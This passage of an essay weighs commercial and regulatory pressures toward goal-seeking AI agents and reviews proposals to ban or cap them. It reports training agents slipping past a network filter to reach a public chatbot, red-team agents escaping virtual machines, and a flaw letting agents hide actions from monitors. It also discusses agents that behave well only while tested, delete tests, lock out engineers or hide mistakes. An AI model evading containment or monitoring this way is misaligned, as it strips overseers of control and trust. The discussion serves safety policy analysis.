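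Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection when developers choose between versions of their predictor. They can't forbid customers to choose between companies.

### What companies were doing in late 2026

By late 2026, the leading companies were training agents with large-scale reinforcement learning. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI gives models in training the browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments they need for their tasks. Many of its recent models are meant to power agents that browse the web and use apps for their owners.

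The tasks have also become longer. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate was an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. (METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.)

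People still work alongside agents, even at OpenAI, which has strong reasons to let agents work alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that among successful tasks there that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention, and that the agents rarely did high-level planning. Success rates generally rose between January and July, so this reliance on people may not last. For now, though, the findings suggest that much of the value comes from people and agents working together.

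OpenAI has also stopped training twice since the attack on Hugging Face. The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, which Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes. An agent in training had to find information. It used the search tool OpenAI provided, tried and failed to reach search engines directly, then got past a weak network filter to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes. This is a small but clear example of persistence, and it happened even though the training already penalised such escapes.

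OpenAI has ended that pause and says it resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its training environments. They used previously unknown software flaws to escape the virtual machines meant to contain them and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it then fixed those flaws. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research separately found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

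OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company's models now train in an "offline world" of stored web pages with no connection to the internet. OpenAI changed what its agents can reach while they learn, but it still trains them with reinforcement learning.

### Incidents and buyers

Accidents make agents more expensive, which could weaken the pressure to build them. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had caused the delay. A company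 that sold only forecasts and advice would avoid much of this expense.

So far, however, the companies have spent money on better containment and continued development. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successors, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors to release models quickly. Branwen mentions the older case of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated trading went disastrously wrong. Other high-frequency traders still couldn't afford to have a person approve each trade.

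Accidents are more likely to deter customers from buying agents if the customers pay for the damage. Suppose a company saves $200 each time it lets an agent finish a software repair unsupervised, and one such repair in 10,000 causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $100 per repair, so the agent is worth using. If accidents are ten times as common, the expected damage is $1,000, and the company should go back to a system that proposes repairs to an engineer. But if 90% of the damage falls on other people, the company expects to pay only $100 and will keep using the agent. Rules that made it pay for all the damage would give it a reason to switch back.

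Buyers may also have their own reasons to want bounded systems. An agent that deletes the tests or locks out the engineer is no use to someone who wants working software. Reliability includes doing the job the way the customer meant, so competition should reward systems that people can direct, just as it produced cars that are both more powerful and safer than early ones. This is a good reason to doubt that the market will select for relentless agents, but a poor reason to expect no agents at all, because customers still want an agent that persists within limits. Customers also punish only the failures they notice, so a system that hid its mistakes well would sell better than one that didn't.

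*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) gives a more surprising reason for doubt. It uses a mathematical model of an economy in which people and AI agents choose whose products and services to use. If some agents are much more powerful than everyone else, then in equilibrium nobody less powerful uses their products and services, and these agents contribute nothing to anyone else's economic welfare.

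If that were right, ordinary customers would have no reason to pay for superintelligent agents. But the result depends on how powerful the agents are, not on whether they have goals, so it would apply equally to a very powerful predictor that sold its forecasts. A lack of customers also wouldn't stop developers who want such agents for themselves. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that in November 2026 people at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep some future models inside their laboratories. Agents kept this way would exist without any customers.

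### Rules about agents

A law that applied to every developer would remove the disadvantage of not building agents. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell made the most direct proposal of this kind in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They focus on *long-term planning agents*, which prefer plans that they expect to do more for some goal over a long time horizon. A capable enough long-term planning agent trained by reinforcement learning would have a reason to stop people from interfering with its reward.

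They don't think testing can solve this. A test that gives the agent a real chance to escape human control is dangerous if the agent doesn't realise it is being tested. If it does realise, it can behave well until the test is over. They therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

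This would regulate systems by what they are designed to do, without waiting for them to misbehave. Deciding which systems fit the description would be difficult. The scaffold that picked the action most likely to get the tests passed by Friday would fit if the deadline were ten years away, but its predictor would not, so regulators would have to examine whole systems and not just models. MONA is even harder to classify, because training with a short horizon could produce a system that carries out plans lasting months.

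Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, draws the boundary differently in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He would forbid systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, and allow "tool AI", which lacks at least one of these properties. Examples of tool AI include an auction bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo, which is extremely capable but narrow. Systems with two of the properties would need much more careful management than those with one.

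By this standard AlphaGo is a tool, even though its developers trained it to win and it pursues that goal very effectively. Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions, but he isn't trying to eliminate goals. He also wants any autonomy to come with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a good reason to believe it. He hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually provide some of these guarantees, for example by showing that people can always switch a program off. Researchers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but doing this for a large neural network would be much harder.

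Aguirre thinks that tools would provide nearly everything people want from AI, because better instruments would make existing physicists and doctors far more productive. He accepts that cures for some diseases would come later, and considers this a real loss. But he argues that people can wait for benefits that only more autonomous systems can provide until somebody knows how to build those systems safely, whereas they may not be able to undo a disaster. This argument is persuasive for humanity as a whole, but less so for a patient who needs the cure this year. It also depends on everybody waiting. Aguirre's answer to whether people can manage powerful tools is "a clear…maybe", because tools could still help criminals, displace workers and manipulate people.

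A weak point in his proposal is the recommendation to build general and capable systems out of controllable parts. Carlsmith's automated chief executive is made of such parts. Whether the whole system remains a tool depends on how many of the decisions people still make, and competition would push them to make fewer.

International rivalry makes any of these rules harder to keep. Genewein and colleagues describe the view that states which adopt powerful technologies tend to survive and expand, while those that refuse lose influence. If only some countries restrict agents, developers may move to the others. Genewein and colleagues consider common international standards hard to reach and perhaps unrealistic, but they also expect that a large accident or near miss could turn the public and the law against further development, even where it would be profitable. Aguirre argues that if nobody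 can control the system countries are racing to build, the country that wins the race will only be the first to lose control.

Several people in the industry have asked for limits. At the end of November 2026, Amodei proposed principles for American law, saying that voluntary measures weren't enough. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), these include risk assessments before each new round of training, mandatory testing, and a regulator that could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. OpenAI's leaders replied by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI could become.

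A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that developers agree to a common limit on capability until they could monitor their models better. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), one of his proposed measures is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token, roughly what pretraining optimises. A cap on perplexity alone would restrict an honest predictor with no goals, but developers could still apply as much reinforcement learning as they liked to a less accurate network. Exame notes that improvements after pretraining can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity, and that Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

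No developer or government appears to have restricted a training method because it produces goals. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The pause targeted a specific method, but the company used the time to strengthen its training environments and extend its monitoring. It also decided not to restart the run in which the agent reached the chatbot. According to Qianlong, it planned a new run with extra measures to keep the model on its task. This comes closer to changing training because of what the model pursued, but the new run would still use rewards.

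A rule about training methods would be easier to enforce than a rule about goals. Nobody can yet show that a finished system has no dangerous goals, but an inspector with access to a developer's code and records could check what the training rewarded, over how long a period, and whether the developer had chosen between models by their results. The inspector would have to keep checking after the system was released, because a customer could quickly add a scaffold.
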